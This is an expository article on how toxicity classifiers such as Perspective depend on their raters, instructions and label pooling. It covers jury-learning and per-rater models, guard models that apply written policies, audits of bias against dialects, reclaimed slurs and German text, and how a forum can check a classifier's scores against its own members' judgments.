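The observed share is always on the same side of one half as q, but closer to it. Clearer buttons would therefore push shares away from one half but never across it. When new instructions move a comment's share from 0.45 to 0.95, they have done more than prevent such slips. They may have corrected a one-sided mistake, such as many raters failing to recognise an insult, or changed the standard raters apply. Developers can find out which by asking raters to explain their answers.

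Careful raters can also follow whichever standard they are given, so the same people can label a text differently without making a mistake. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), the five authors relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets under a strict standard, a relaxed one, and one based on the group the text seemed to come from or be about. The majority label for a text could change with the standard, although the raters were the same. The exercise was small, and the authors expected this result.

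A developer may be right to change what the classifier estimates. A forum that wants to enforce its own rule on quoted slurs needs labels made under that rule. The resulting score estimates how trained raters would apply that forum's rule. A forum with a different rule has no reason to trust this score more than one based on labels made under vaguer instructions.

### What a dataset has to publish

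To interpret a score, readers need enough detail to ask new raters the same question in the same way, which a description such as "Raters labelled each comment for toxicity" doesn't give them.

| Detail to publish | What users can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Full question, definitions and examples | Which standard the raters applied, and how it treats cases such as quotation and satire |
| Whether raters judged features or a rule violation | Whether the score is suitable for enforcing a rule |
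| Answer options and how the developers coded them | What counts as a "toxic" answer |
| Screenshots, with the order of questions and texts | Whether the layout raised or lowered the label rates |
| Context shown with each text | Whether raters judged a comment or a reply |
| Training, screening questions and their correct answers | Which views the developers taught or filtered out |
| Raters per text, pooling rule and individual answers | Whether the label is a share or a vote |
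| Dates of labelling | Whether the meaning of words has changed since |

The label also depends on how developers code the answers. *TIDE* (2023), which adapted Perspective's instructions, discards "not sure" answers and describes Perspective's process as similar. If four raters say that a comment is toxic, five say that it isn't and one is not sure, the label is 0.44 when developers discard the "not sure" answer and 0.40 when they count it in the total. The order of the texts may also affect the scores. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

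For labels from a language model, Reiter and colleagues would add the model and its version, the prompt, the number of texts per prompt, any request for confidence, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the date. They also recommend running at least two reasonable designs on the same texts. If a study depends on an absolute rate, they recommend reporting the range across a broader set of designs. Kern and colleagues similarly suggest varying the task when collecting labels from people.

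Few papers give this much detail about their annotation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and reported any training for 18.7%. Even these rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract.

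## Models that predict chosen groups or apply a written rule

An ordinary toxicity classifier takes only a text as input, so its users have to accept whichever raters and instructions produced the training labels. A developer can instead build a model that also takes the rater or the instructions as input. Users can then ask how a particular group would judge a comment, or whether the comment breaks a particular rule.

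### One output for each rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Their model first turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. From these, 18 small output layers, one for each annotator, predict how each annotator would label the post. Each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared part of the model learns from all of them. For a new post, the model outputs the majority label among the 18 predictions.

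The new model changes the estimand to how all 18 annotators would vote on a post. Each post had about three annotators, so an ordinary majority label depends on who happened to see it.

Davani and colleagues still tested the model with separate outputs against the original majority labels. It scored 59.5 on F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged. The same model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Eighteen entirely separate models scored 53.5, probably because each learned from just one annotator's posts. The first two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the one with separate outputs matched the annotators' majority on about two-thirds of these. It gained mostly by clearing harmless posts that the model trained on majority labels had flagged, many of which contained slurs or the names of social groups, but it also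 missed more hateful posts.

The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where some annotators had contributed fewer than 100 labels, the model with separate outputs beat the one trained on majority labels on two of six emotions. Only 1.6% of labels for fear were positive, so a person with 100 labels would typically provide one or two positive examples. When the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the model with separate outputs did better on four of the six emotions.

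### Naming the jury

A separate output for each person is impractical when a dataset has thousands of raters. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) adapted a recommendation method used by shopping and film sites. They trained it on Kumar and colleagues' ratings of 107,620 comments, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most people rated only 20 comments.

The model takes a comment, a rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It learns a list of numbers for every rater and every group, combines them with a representation of the comment, and predicts the rating that person would give. The group numbers let it use ratings from similar raters, and the individual numbers let it predict where a rater differs from the group.

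The user then specifies what kind of rater should fill each seat on a jury, which usually has twelve seats. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and returns the median result.

For the divided comment, "Of course you people are upset again", a jury with ten seats for group A and two for group B has an expected share of (10 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.90)/12, or about 0.36. With seven seats for A and five for B, the share is 0.52. A site that removes comments above 0.5 would change its decision if three seats moved from A to B. Gordon and colleagues built a search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

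On new comments, the jury model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version whose only information about the raters was their groups, and 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The standard classifier was also less accurate for Black raters (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the full jury model's errors for the two groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

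Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose twelve-seat juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries in the analysis had 2.9 times the dataset's proportion of non-White raters and 31.5 times its proportion of non-binary raters. On average, a jury's verdict differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

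The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because the two sets of verdicts came from different models. Even if the jury had the same make-up as the dataset, its verdicts would also have differed from the standard classifier's on some comments. Subtracting the percentage of those comments from the 13.6% would give a better estimate of how many decisions changed because of who was on the jury.

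Users can also vary the jury by topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo. This may suit a moderator, but it makes scores hard to compare across topics, since a higher score could reflect a different jury rather than a different reaction from the same people.

### What helps to predict a rater

In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), Jaggi, Murali and colleagues used the same dataset to compare three kinds of information about raters: their demographics, their previous ratings, and their answers to survey questions, such as which social media they used and whether they thought toxic content was a problem. They gave this information to two language models in a prompt. They also used two embedding models, which turn text into numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. The table shows the average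 error in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Information besides the comment | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding model | Large embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Previous ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Previous ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
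| All three | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Previous ratings helped more than demographics with every model. Once a model had the ratings and survey answers, adding demographics reduced the error by just 0.01 in three cases. The reduction was larger for the large embedding model, at 0.08, but that model had done worse with ratings and survey answers together than with ratings alone. More information shouldn't make predictions worse, so differences of a few hundredths here may be due to chance variation in training.

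The best error matches the 0.61 from jury learning, but information about the rater reduced the error by 0.14 points here, compared with 0.29 in the jury study. Given only the comment, the large embedding model had an error of 0.75, while the standard classifier in the jury study had an error of 0.90. Some of the apparent benefit of modelling individual raters may come from comparing those models with a weak classifier, although the two studies may not have used the same test comments.

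Twenty ratings also give limited information about a person. If someone's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.22 points, which is small enough to tell strict raters from lenient ones. But if only two of the comments concern religion, the standard error of the person's average on religion is about 0.71 points, and the model has to rely on ratings from other people who seem similar.

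Relying on similar people can lead to stereotyping. A juror who fills the "conservative" seat might be a poor guide to other conservatives, so Gordon and colleagues model individuals and show users how much the members of a group differ. Their system also does not fill seats from groups with too few raters. A forum's users are usually not in the dataset, so choosing jurors with the same demographics assumes that the raters judge as those users would. But Maurer and colleagues split one pool of raters into two demographically matched halves and found that many patterns in one half did not recur in the other.

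Developers can group raters by how often they agree rather than by demographics. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this and reports better results than either majority labels or a separate model for each rater, with less computation. Pooling similar raters also gives each part of the model more labels to learn from. But a moderator can't easily choose between "cluster 2" and "cluster 3" without first working out what the raters in each have in common.

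Jaggi and colleagues also found a privacy problem. From the survey answers alone, a model could predict raters' gender with 63% accuracy and their race with 47%, which was substantially better than chance. A survey that leaves out demographic questions may therefore still reveal raters' demographics.

### Predicting the spread of answers

A model can also predict the distribution of answers without predicting who gives which answer. Developers train such a model on "soft labels", which record the proportion of raters who chose each option. Learning with Disagreements, a series of public competitions, asks teams to predict these distributions.

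When raters answer yes or no, soft labels add nothing to a classifier trained on proportions, because the share of raters who say yes already determines the whole distribution. Soft labels become useful when raters have more than two options, because an average can then hide opposing answers, as it did for the April Fools' Day tweet.

Lu and colleagues trained a language model to report disagreement and explain why people might disagree about a text, but their annotators had not given reasons. They gave GPT-4o the majority label and the split among annotators, had it write example explanations, and checked these by hand. In the first phase of training, texts on which annotators agreed counted more towards learning the label, and divisive texts counted more towards learning the explanation. Ignoring a small smoothing term, a unanimous text had five times the weight of a 60/40 text in learning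 the label. The model can learn how often people disagree, but it learns to explain their disagreement from GPT-4o's guesses.

Finding contested texts may not require modelling individual raters. When Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement, its predictions correlated with actual disagreement at 0.47, about as well as the spread of votes among the 18 separate outputs did. Such a model could send divisive posts to human moderators, but its predictions wouldn't show whether the people objecting were the ones the post was about.

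### How many people one decision satisfies

Even a moderator with a perfect forecast of the spread of ratings has to either keep a comment or remove it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to measure how well such decisions match individual raters' judgements.

The method first estimates how often raters contradict themselves. Civil Comments includes 100,696 repeat ratings, in which people judged a comment they had already rated. If people depart from their usual answer with probability p, two of their ratings of the same comment will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.176.

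The method then removes these slips from the observed share:

stable share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

A comment that 60% of raters called toxic has a stable share of about 65%, which is found by reversing the earlier calculation about raters who press the wrong button. Finally, Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels for each comment from its stable share and checked the classifier's answer against each label.

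They tested a popular design from Jigsaw's competition and an "oracle" that always gives the majority label. Precision is the proportion of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the proportion of toxic comments that the classifier flags. ROC AUC is the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a non-toxic one, with ties counting as half.

| Classifier and test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
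|---|---|---|---|
| Competition model, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Competition model, individual judgements | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Oracle, majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle, individual judgements | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The oracle always sides with the majority, and its recall is only about half because about half of all individual "toxic" judgements concerned comments that the majority did not call toxic. Raters who contradict themselves can't fully explain this, because the method has already tried to remove their inconsistent judgements. The same method barely lowered an oracle's score on a task with clearer answers, identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, where the oracle's accuracy was 99.7%.

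A classifier can get a higher ROC AUC than the oracle, although Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. The oracle outputs only yes or no, while a classifier can output a graded score, which can rank comments better. Suppose that 10% of raters call one comment toxic and 40% call another toxic. The oracle gives both the same label and gets an AUC of 0.5, but a classifier that returned 0.1 and 0.4 would get 0.7. A graded score still can't produce a single keep-or-remove decision that satisfies raters who disagree.

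The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers estimate slips. A second method, which uses patterns across raters, gives the oracle an AUC of 0.806 and a recall of 0.623. Gordon and colleagues also checked the correction on a small set of comments that the same people had rated at least three times. It closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's uncorrected accuracy and its accuracy based on each person's most common answer.

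Repeat ratings could in principle distinguish the comment that divides groups A and B from the one with the same share that everybody finds borderline. People would contradict themselves about 34% of the time on the first and 47% on the second. But few people had rated a comment more than twice, so the researchers estimated one slip rate for all comments with a similar level of disagreement, and their correction would treat these two comments identically.

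### Supplying the policy with the text

With guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, users choose a written policy instead of a group of raters. The model takes the policy and the text as input and generates a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A developer can use the probability of that verdict as a score. Users can edit the policy without collecting new labels.

The model still has to interpret the policy. Suppose a forum's policy is "Remove personal attacks" and someone posts "haha you guys are a bunch of losers." The policy doesn't specify whether insulting a whole group counts as a personal attack. The guard model will classify the post anyway, using an interpretation learned from its training text and labelled examples rather than from the forum. If the forum's moderators interpret "personal attacks" differently, the score doesn't estimate how they would apply their own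 rule.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) examines how annotators fill such gaps. Five language models, including GPT-4o, judged whether chatbot replies about drugs and weapons were safe. Every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the replies. The dataset had no detailed guidelines, so the policy left almost everything open. A detailed policy would probably reduce the disagreement.

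To find out what each annotator was reacting to, the researchers listed 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and recorded which ones appeared in each text. They fitted simple rules that predict an annotator's labels from these concepts. When they told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, the fitted rules correctly showed which instruction it had received, so written instructions can change a model's labels in the intended way on clear cases. But the rules matched the five models' labels only 71% to 83% of the time. Two models often agreed with each other more than that, so a small difference between their rules may not reflect a real difference between the models.

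Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to human raters in the DICES chatbot data and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The first group had misread the task, but the instructions didn't settle the other two cases. (The analysis used all 123 original raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work, so carelessness may explain some of the misreadings.)

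A guard model trained on such labels would tend to learn the most common reading, and later adding "judge only the reply" to the policy might not override it. The forum's own moderators can check this by labeling difficult examples and comparing their answers with the model's. Where the answers differ, the forum can add a clause to its policy, but for each clause it has to decide what it wants to allow.

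### Choosing between juries and policies

More accurate predictions don't help a moderator choose a jury. Even a model that predicted both groups perfectly would give the divided comment a different score for each mix of jurors, and all of those scores would be correct. Testing them against the original pooled labels would only favour the jury that happened to match the mix of raters the company recruited.

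Thirteen of the moderators in the jury study said they chose jurors for diversity or equal representation, and ten said they gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. These aims can conflict. If a forum has few gay members but many posts about gay people, a jury that represents the people under discussion will have many more gay jurors than one that represents the forum's members.

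To keep the majority from outvoting minorities, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the model flags whatever any of these groups considers unsafe. But their rules can only make a text less acceptable, so adding LGBTQ raters' rules to the control raters' could not stop the model from flagging the comment about fear for gay family members, which only control raters called toxic in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

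Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it, much as lawyers can object to the removal of jurors in an American court. They also warn that platforms might use a jury to avoid responsibility for moderation decisions. The jurors never see the comment or discuss it, and the platform chooses the jurors and decides what to do after their verdict is predicted.

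## Audits of classifiers used on other speakers and communities

Many websites run a finished classifier on their users' posts without choosing a jury or writing a policy. If the scores look wrong to those users, the model may be predicting its original raters' answers badly (estimation error), or the original raters may judge such posts differently from the users (the population gap). Most published audits measure the sum of the two.

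### Words that name a group

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early case from Jigsaw itself, describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). A model that had learned little about the surrounding words would treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

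The researchers measured the effect by putting 51 identity terms into template sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by the term, which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic by design. They then tested Jigsaw's remedy by retraining the model with 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles. They labelled 1,000 such passages and found that 99.5% were non-toxic.

For the average term, the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged differed from the overall share by about 15 percentage points before the change and about 10 points after it. (The paper reports sums of 74.13 and 52.94, which must cover all ten training runs, because 51 differences from a single run can't add up to more than 51.) Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help.

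This is probably estimation error. The original raters are very unlikely to have called "I am a gay man" toxic, and the scores improved when the developers added texts without changing the raters. But the researchers decided themselves which templates were toxic, and results on short artificial sentences don't show how often real comments are affected. Borkan and colleagues later ran the test on real comments.

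The problem persisted after the extra passages were added. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) report that Perspective gave a prayer for "muslims suffering out there" a toxicity score of 0.67. Replacing "muslims" with "people" lowered the score to 0.36, although "muslim" had been one of the 51 terms. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

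Ghosh and colleagues also trained their own model on Civil Comments after deleting every comment that contained a word from a list of suspect terms. The model still treated those words differently, and it became worse at recognising toxicity overall. They think the remaining bias may come from the pretrained language model they started with, which had already learned associations from general text. If they're right, some of the bias doesn't come from toxicity raters.

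### Dialect and reclaimed words

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate which tweets were in African American English and which were in "White-aligned" English, then trained a classifier on each collection.

| Result on held-back tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
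|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: flagged "offensive" when raters had not chosen that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Larger collection: flagged "abusive" when raters had not chosen that label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The classifier with the worst false-alarm rate was also more accurate on African American English than on other tweets. This is possible because raters had called most tweets in that collection offensive, especially those in African American English. Suppose 80% of raters would call each tweet in a group offensive. A classifier that estimates this share correctly and flags every tweet with a share above 50% will match about 80% of the labels, but it will also flag every tweet whose own raters happened to say "not offensive". A gap in false alarms can therefore appear even when the model estimates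 its raters' judgement perfectly.

Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. No human had rated these tweets, so the researchers had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. They acknowledge that checking this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

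An experiment on 1,351 tweets gives better evidence about the raters. When raters had no information about dialect, 42.5% of their answers were that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of the toxicity in the original labels thus came from what the raters didn't know or think about, and a classifier that predicted these uninformed raters' labels more accurately would reproduce it.

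The experiment doesn't measure the population gap, though, because it changed the instructions and kept a similar crowd, three-quarters of it White. Workers may also have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A direct test would ask speakers of the dialect to rate the comments. The African American raters in the study by Goyal and colleagues differed little from the control raters overall, but that study didn't choose comments for their dialect. Using experts doesn't necessarily help. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones.

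In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%. Speakers of African American English understand the phrase as harmless, and its general American equivalent scored no more than 7%. Jigsaw has since replaced the model that produced these scores. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues still listed African American English among the things Perspective flags too often, but the studies they cite date from 2019 and 2021.

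Reclaimed words raise a similar difficulty. Dias Oliva and colleagues audited Perspective on tweets by drag queens, who often use words among themselves that would be insults from a stranger. As Goyal and colleagues summarise the finding, Perspective was more likely to score drag queens' non-toxic tweets as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Perspective may still have predicted its raters' judgments correctly, since a stranger who sees a mock insult without knowing its author or audience may well call it toxic, and may not object to a politely worded racist argument. The model could also have given too much weight to words like "gay", as the Wikipedia classifier did. Asking Perspective's raters and the drag queens' followers about the same tweets would distinguish these explanations.

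### The same content in German

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in the German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. To test whether German speakers post ruder tweets, they also translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The originals had a median score of 0.132, and the translations had a median of 0.012.

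In a sample of 10,000 German vaccine tweets, a site removing everything that scored above 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in the original German than in English translation. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, although machine translation can soften an insult. The researchers report similar results for Italian tweets translated into German. *From One to Many* (2024) compared scores across languages for 50 hateful English sentences and also found higher average scores in German and Portuguese than in English.

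No German speaker rated any of these texts for the audit, so it can't show what the right scores would have been. Differences in raters' standards probably don't explain the whole gap, for two reasons. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, though raters anywhere are unlikely to find an encyclopedia rude. More tellingly, a handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, accounted for over 10% of the German results. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts as the cause and found no particular words that explained the repeats.

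The calibration Vidgen and colleagues described could produce these repeated scores. Isotonic regression maps ranges of a model's raw output to a single value, and with few German examples those ranges could be wide. In that case the German scores would be too high but still in roughly the right order. Jigsaw hasn't published enough to confirm this. The audit used versions of Perspective from 2022 and 2023.

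### Insults the raters may not have known

Ghosh and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. "Motherfucker, let it go!" scored 0.97 on Perspective, while "Madarchod, let it go!" scored 0.10. The second sentence, sometimes described as Hindi, is English with a Hindi insult written in Latin letters, as is common on Indian social media.

The 0.10 could even be an accurate estimate of the original raters' judgement, if few of them knew the word. Or they might have recognised it, but the training data had too few examples for the model to learn from.

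The rest of the study also asked local people for ratings, which most audits do not do. The researchers took 73 million tweets from seven countries and, for each country, picked words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They inserted the words into 33 template sentences and grouped the words by how they changed the score. Then they recruited 25 raters in each country and collected five ratings for each of 250 words.

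In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" were in a group that raised Perspective's scores, but Indian raters found this group no more offensive than the words that hardly affected the scores. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive, so the same correction would not have suited both countries. However, these raters judged single words, and nobody asked Perspective's original raters about them, so the audit doesn't show why Perspective's scores differed from local raters' judgments.

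### Hate speech on an ordinary day

A test built from collections of known abuse can easily miss rare or unfamiliar posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet using detailed guidelines that separated hate speech from merely offensive language.

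The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, its closest match to hate speech, rather than its toxicity score. They measured average precision, which is calculated by ranking the tweets from highest score to lowest, finding the share of tweets so far that are hateful at each hateful tweet, and averaging those shares. A random order would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets in the sample.

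| Sample | Hateful tweets | Perspective, average precision | Best open-source classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| German | 1.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% | None available |

The low figures partly reflect how rare hate speech is. Perspective did about 25 times better than random ordering in India and more than 40 times better in Kenya, though the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. The absolute figures still matter to a moderator because they determine how many harmless posts end up in the queue.

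Much of the shortfall came from a difference in what counts as hateful. Of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful under the *HateDay* guidelines. A model that perfectly predicted the ratings of people who counted insults as attacks would still rank such tweets high. The Nigerian result also suggests that definitions matter. The open-source classifier that did so much better there came from a project whose definition and instructions those guidelines partly reused. But it was also trained on Nigerian tweets, so Tonneau and colleagues can't separate the effect of shared instructions from that of familiar language.

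### An experiment that separates the causes

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that such disparities in Perspective are "measurable but not explicable" because Jigsaw hasn't documented its raters. A developer with full records could recruit new people from the original rater population and from the target population, and have both groups rate the same posts during the same weeks, with the same instructions, screens and context.

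The table uses invented averages for three kinds of post and splits the error in each score into its two parts.

| Kind of post | Score | Original population | Local readers | Estimation error | Population gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting in dialect | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Reclaimed slur between friends | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| Local insult | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

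An audit that compared the scores only with local readers' ratings would find the same excess of 0.55 for the greeting and the slur, but the remedies differ. Training on more greetings rated by the original kind of rater would lower the greeting's score to about 0.20. More ratings of the slur from those raters would leave its score at about 0.65, so the developer would need ratings from other people to correct it.

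This way of splitting the error works only if the scores are meant to be shares of raters. With a normalised score like Perspective's, the developer would first have to fit a curve from scores to the original population's answers on ordinary posts, then check whether dialect posts deviate from it. To separate the effect of who is rating from the effect of the instructions, the developer could also ask a second group of local readers to apply the forum's own rule.

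The study by Goyal and colleagues used part of this design. None of its three rater pools was a new sample from the original Civil Comments raters, so the study compared populations but did not isolate the model's error.

### What a forum can test for itself

A forum that adopts a classifier usually can't reach the original raters, but it can check whether the scores match its own members' judgments. For example, a Nigerian football forum might have 100,000 posts a month, some in standard English and some in Nigerian Pidgin. It wants to hide posts that most members would call toxic, and its provider suggests a cut-off of 0.7.

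The forum can sample posts by classifier score, as long as it includes posts with low scores. Labelling a purely random sample would be wasteful, since 20,000 random tweets from some countries included only a few dozen hateful ones. Several members from all parts of the forum judge each post in its thread, without seeing its score.

| Score | Posts a month | Posts labelled | Toxic to most members | Estimated toxic posts a month |
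|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 7,000 | 300 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,000 | 300 | 180 | 1,800 |

After weighting, the classifier catches an estimated 1,800 of 4,100 toxic posts, or 44%. In the labelled sample, 180 of the 243 toxic posts (74%) score above 0.7, but each labelled post in the bottom row represents ten posts on the forum, while each in the top row represents 300. The 44% estimate is uncertain because the sample has only three toxic posts in the lowest band, where the true rate of toxic posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The forum should label more low-scoring posts before relying on the estimate.

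Next, the forum checks whether the scores rank posts as its members do, for example by calculating the ROC AUC, again weighted for how it sampled the posts. In the study by Vidgen and colleagues, Perspective ranked tweets well even though its scores were far too high judged by their annotators' labels. A forum that gets a similar result can keep the classifier and change the cut-off. It should choose the new cut-off using half of the labelled posts and test it on the other half.

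The forum also has to repeat the check for different kinds of post, because the classifier can do well on average but badly on a minority of posts. Suppose that 1,000 posts score above the new cut-off and members call 900 of them toxic. If 50 of the 1,000 are in Pidgin and members call only ten of those toxic, the forum is wrong about 10% of all the posts it hides but 80% of the Pidgin ones.

Sometimes a classifier ranks comments correctly within each group but not across groups. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model that gives higher scores to any comment containing the word "short". When a toxic comment is paired with a non-toxic one from the same group, the model scores the toxic one higher in 93% of pairs. When the groups are pooled, this falls to 79%. A separate cut-off for each group would solve this. That is practical for German and English, which software can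 easily tell apart. For dialects, the forum would have to guess each author's dialect and treat people differently based on that guess, and many posts mix dialects.

No cut-off helps if the classifier also ranks posts in the wrong order within a group. If friendly Pidgin teasing scores 0.9 and a vicious local insult scores 0.2, any cut-off low enough to hide the insult also hides the teasing. The forum then needs a model trained on its own members' labels, or human moderators for the posts the classifier handles badly. Human review can be expensive. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models would mean reviewing at least 10% of everything posted.

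The forum should keep its labelled posts and score them again whenever the provider might have changed the model. It also needs to label some new posts from time to time, because the old ones won't contain insults that members have invented since.

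## What published toxicity measurements can support

A forum that labels its own posts can correct the classifier it uses, but researchers who compare platforms, years or language models often have only the scores. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), for example, used Perspective to study whether partisans on X were toxic mainly among themselves or towards their opponents during the 2024 American election.

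Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by what each did with Perspective. Researchers evaluated it as a baseline model in 83 papers, and used its scores to measure public discourse in 50, to evaluate language models in 61, and to filter the text that models learn from in 29. The other 18 papers criticised the tool. These categories are a little rough, since a language model that sorted the papers as a check agreed with the human label only about 80% of the time. Still, roughly 140 papers used the scores to produce findings or filter training data, so errors in the scores carried over into those findings or data.

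### What has to be equal on both sides

A toxicity classifier can show whether toxicity has risen or fallen even if nobody can say what a score of 0.7 means, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

For any text, the score differs from the share of readers who would call it toxic by an estimation error plus a population gap. Averaging over the posts on platforms X and Y and subtracting gives

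difference in scores = difference in readers' judgement + difference in estimation error + difference in population gap

The last two terms vanish if the classifier's errors, whatever their size, are equally large on both sides and its raters' standards are equally far from the readers' standards on both sides.

Most published claims count texts above a cut-off instead of averaging. Let p be the share of texts that readers would call toxic, r the share of those that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Then

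flagged share = f + (r − f)p

If r and f are the same for both groups of texts, and r is larger than f, the group with the larger share of toxic texts also has the larger share flagged. The size of the difference is less reliable. With r = 0.60 and f = 0.05, a doubling of toxic texts from 4% to 8% raises the flagged share from 7.2% to 9.4%, an increase of 31%. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade in tweets by members of Congress. If the classifier's error rates stayed constant, the direction is right, but the true increase could be much larger than 23%.

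Averages are riskier than counts when the developer has rescaled the scores, as Jigsaw did. If 30% of raters would call each post on X toxic, and on Y the figure is 5% for half the posts and 60% for the other half, then Y has the higher average, at 32.5%. Multiplying the odds by 11.5, as in the earlier illustration of Jigsaw's normalisation, changes X's average to 0.83 and Y's to 0.66. X now has the higher average, even though the order of the individual posts is unchanged. Counting the posts above a cut-off avoids this problem as long as the cut-off is rescaled in the same way.

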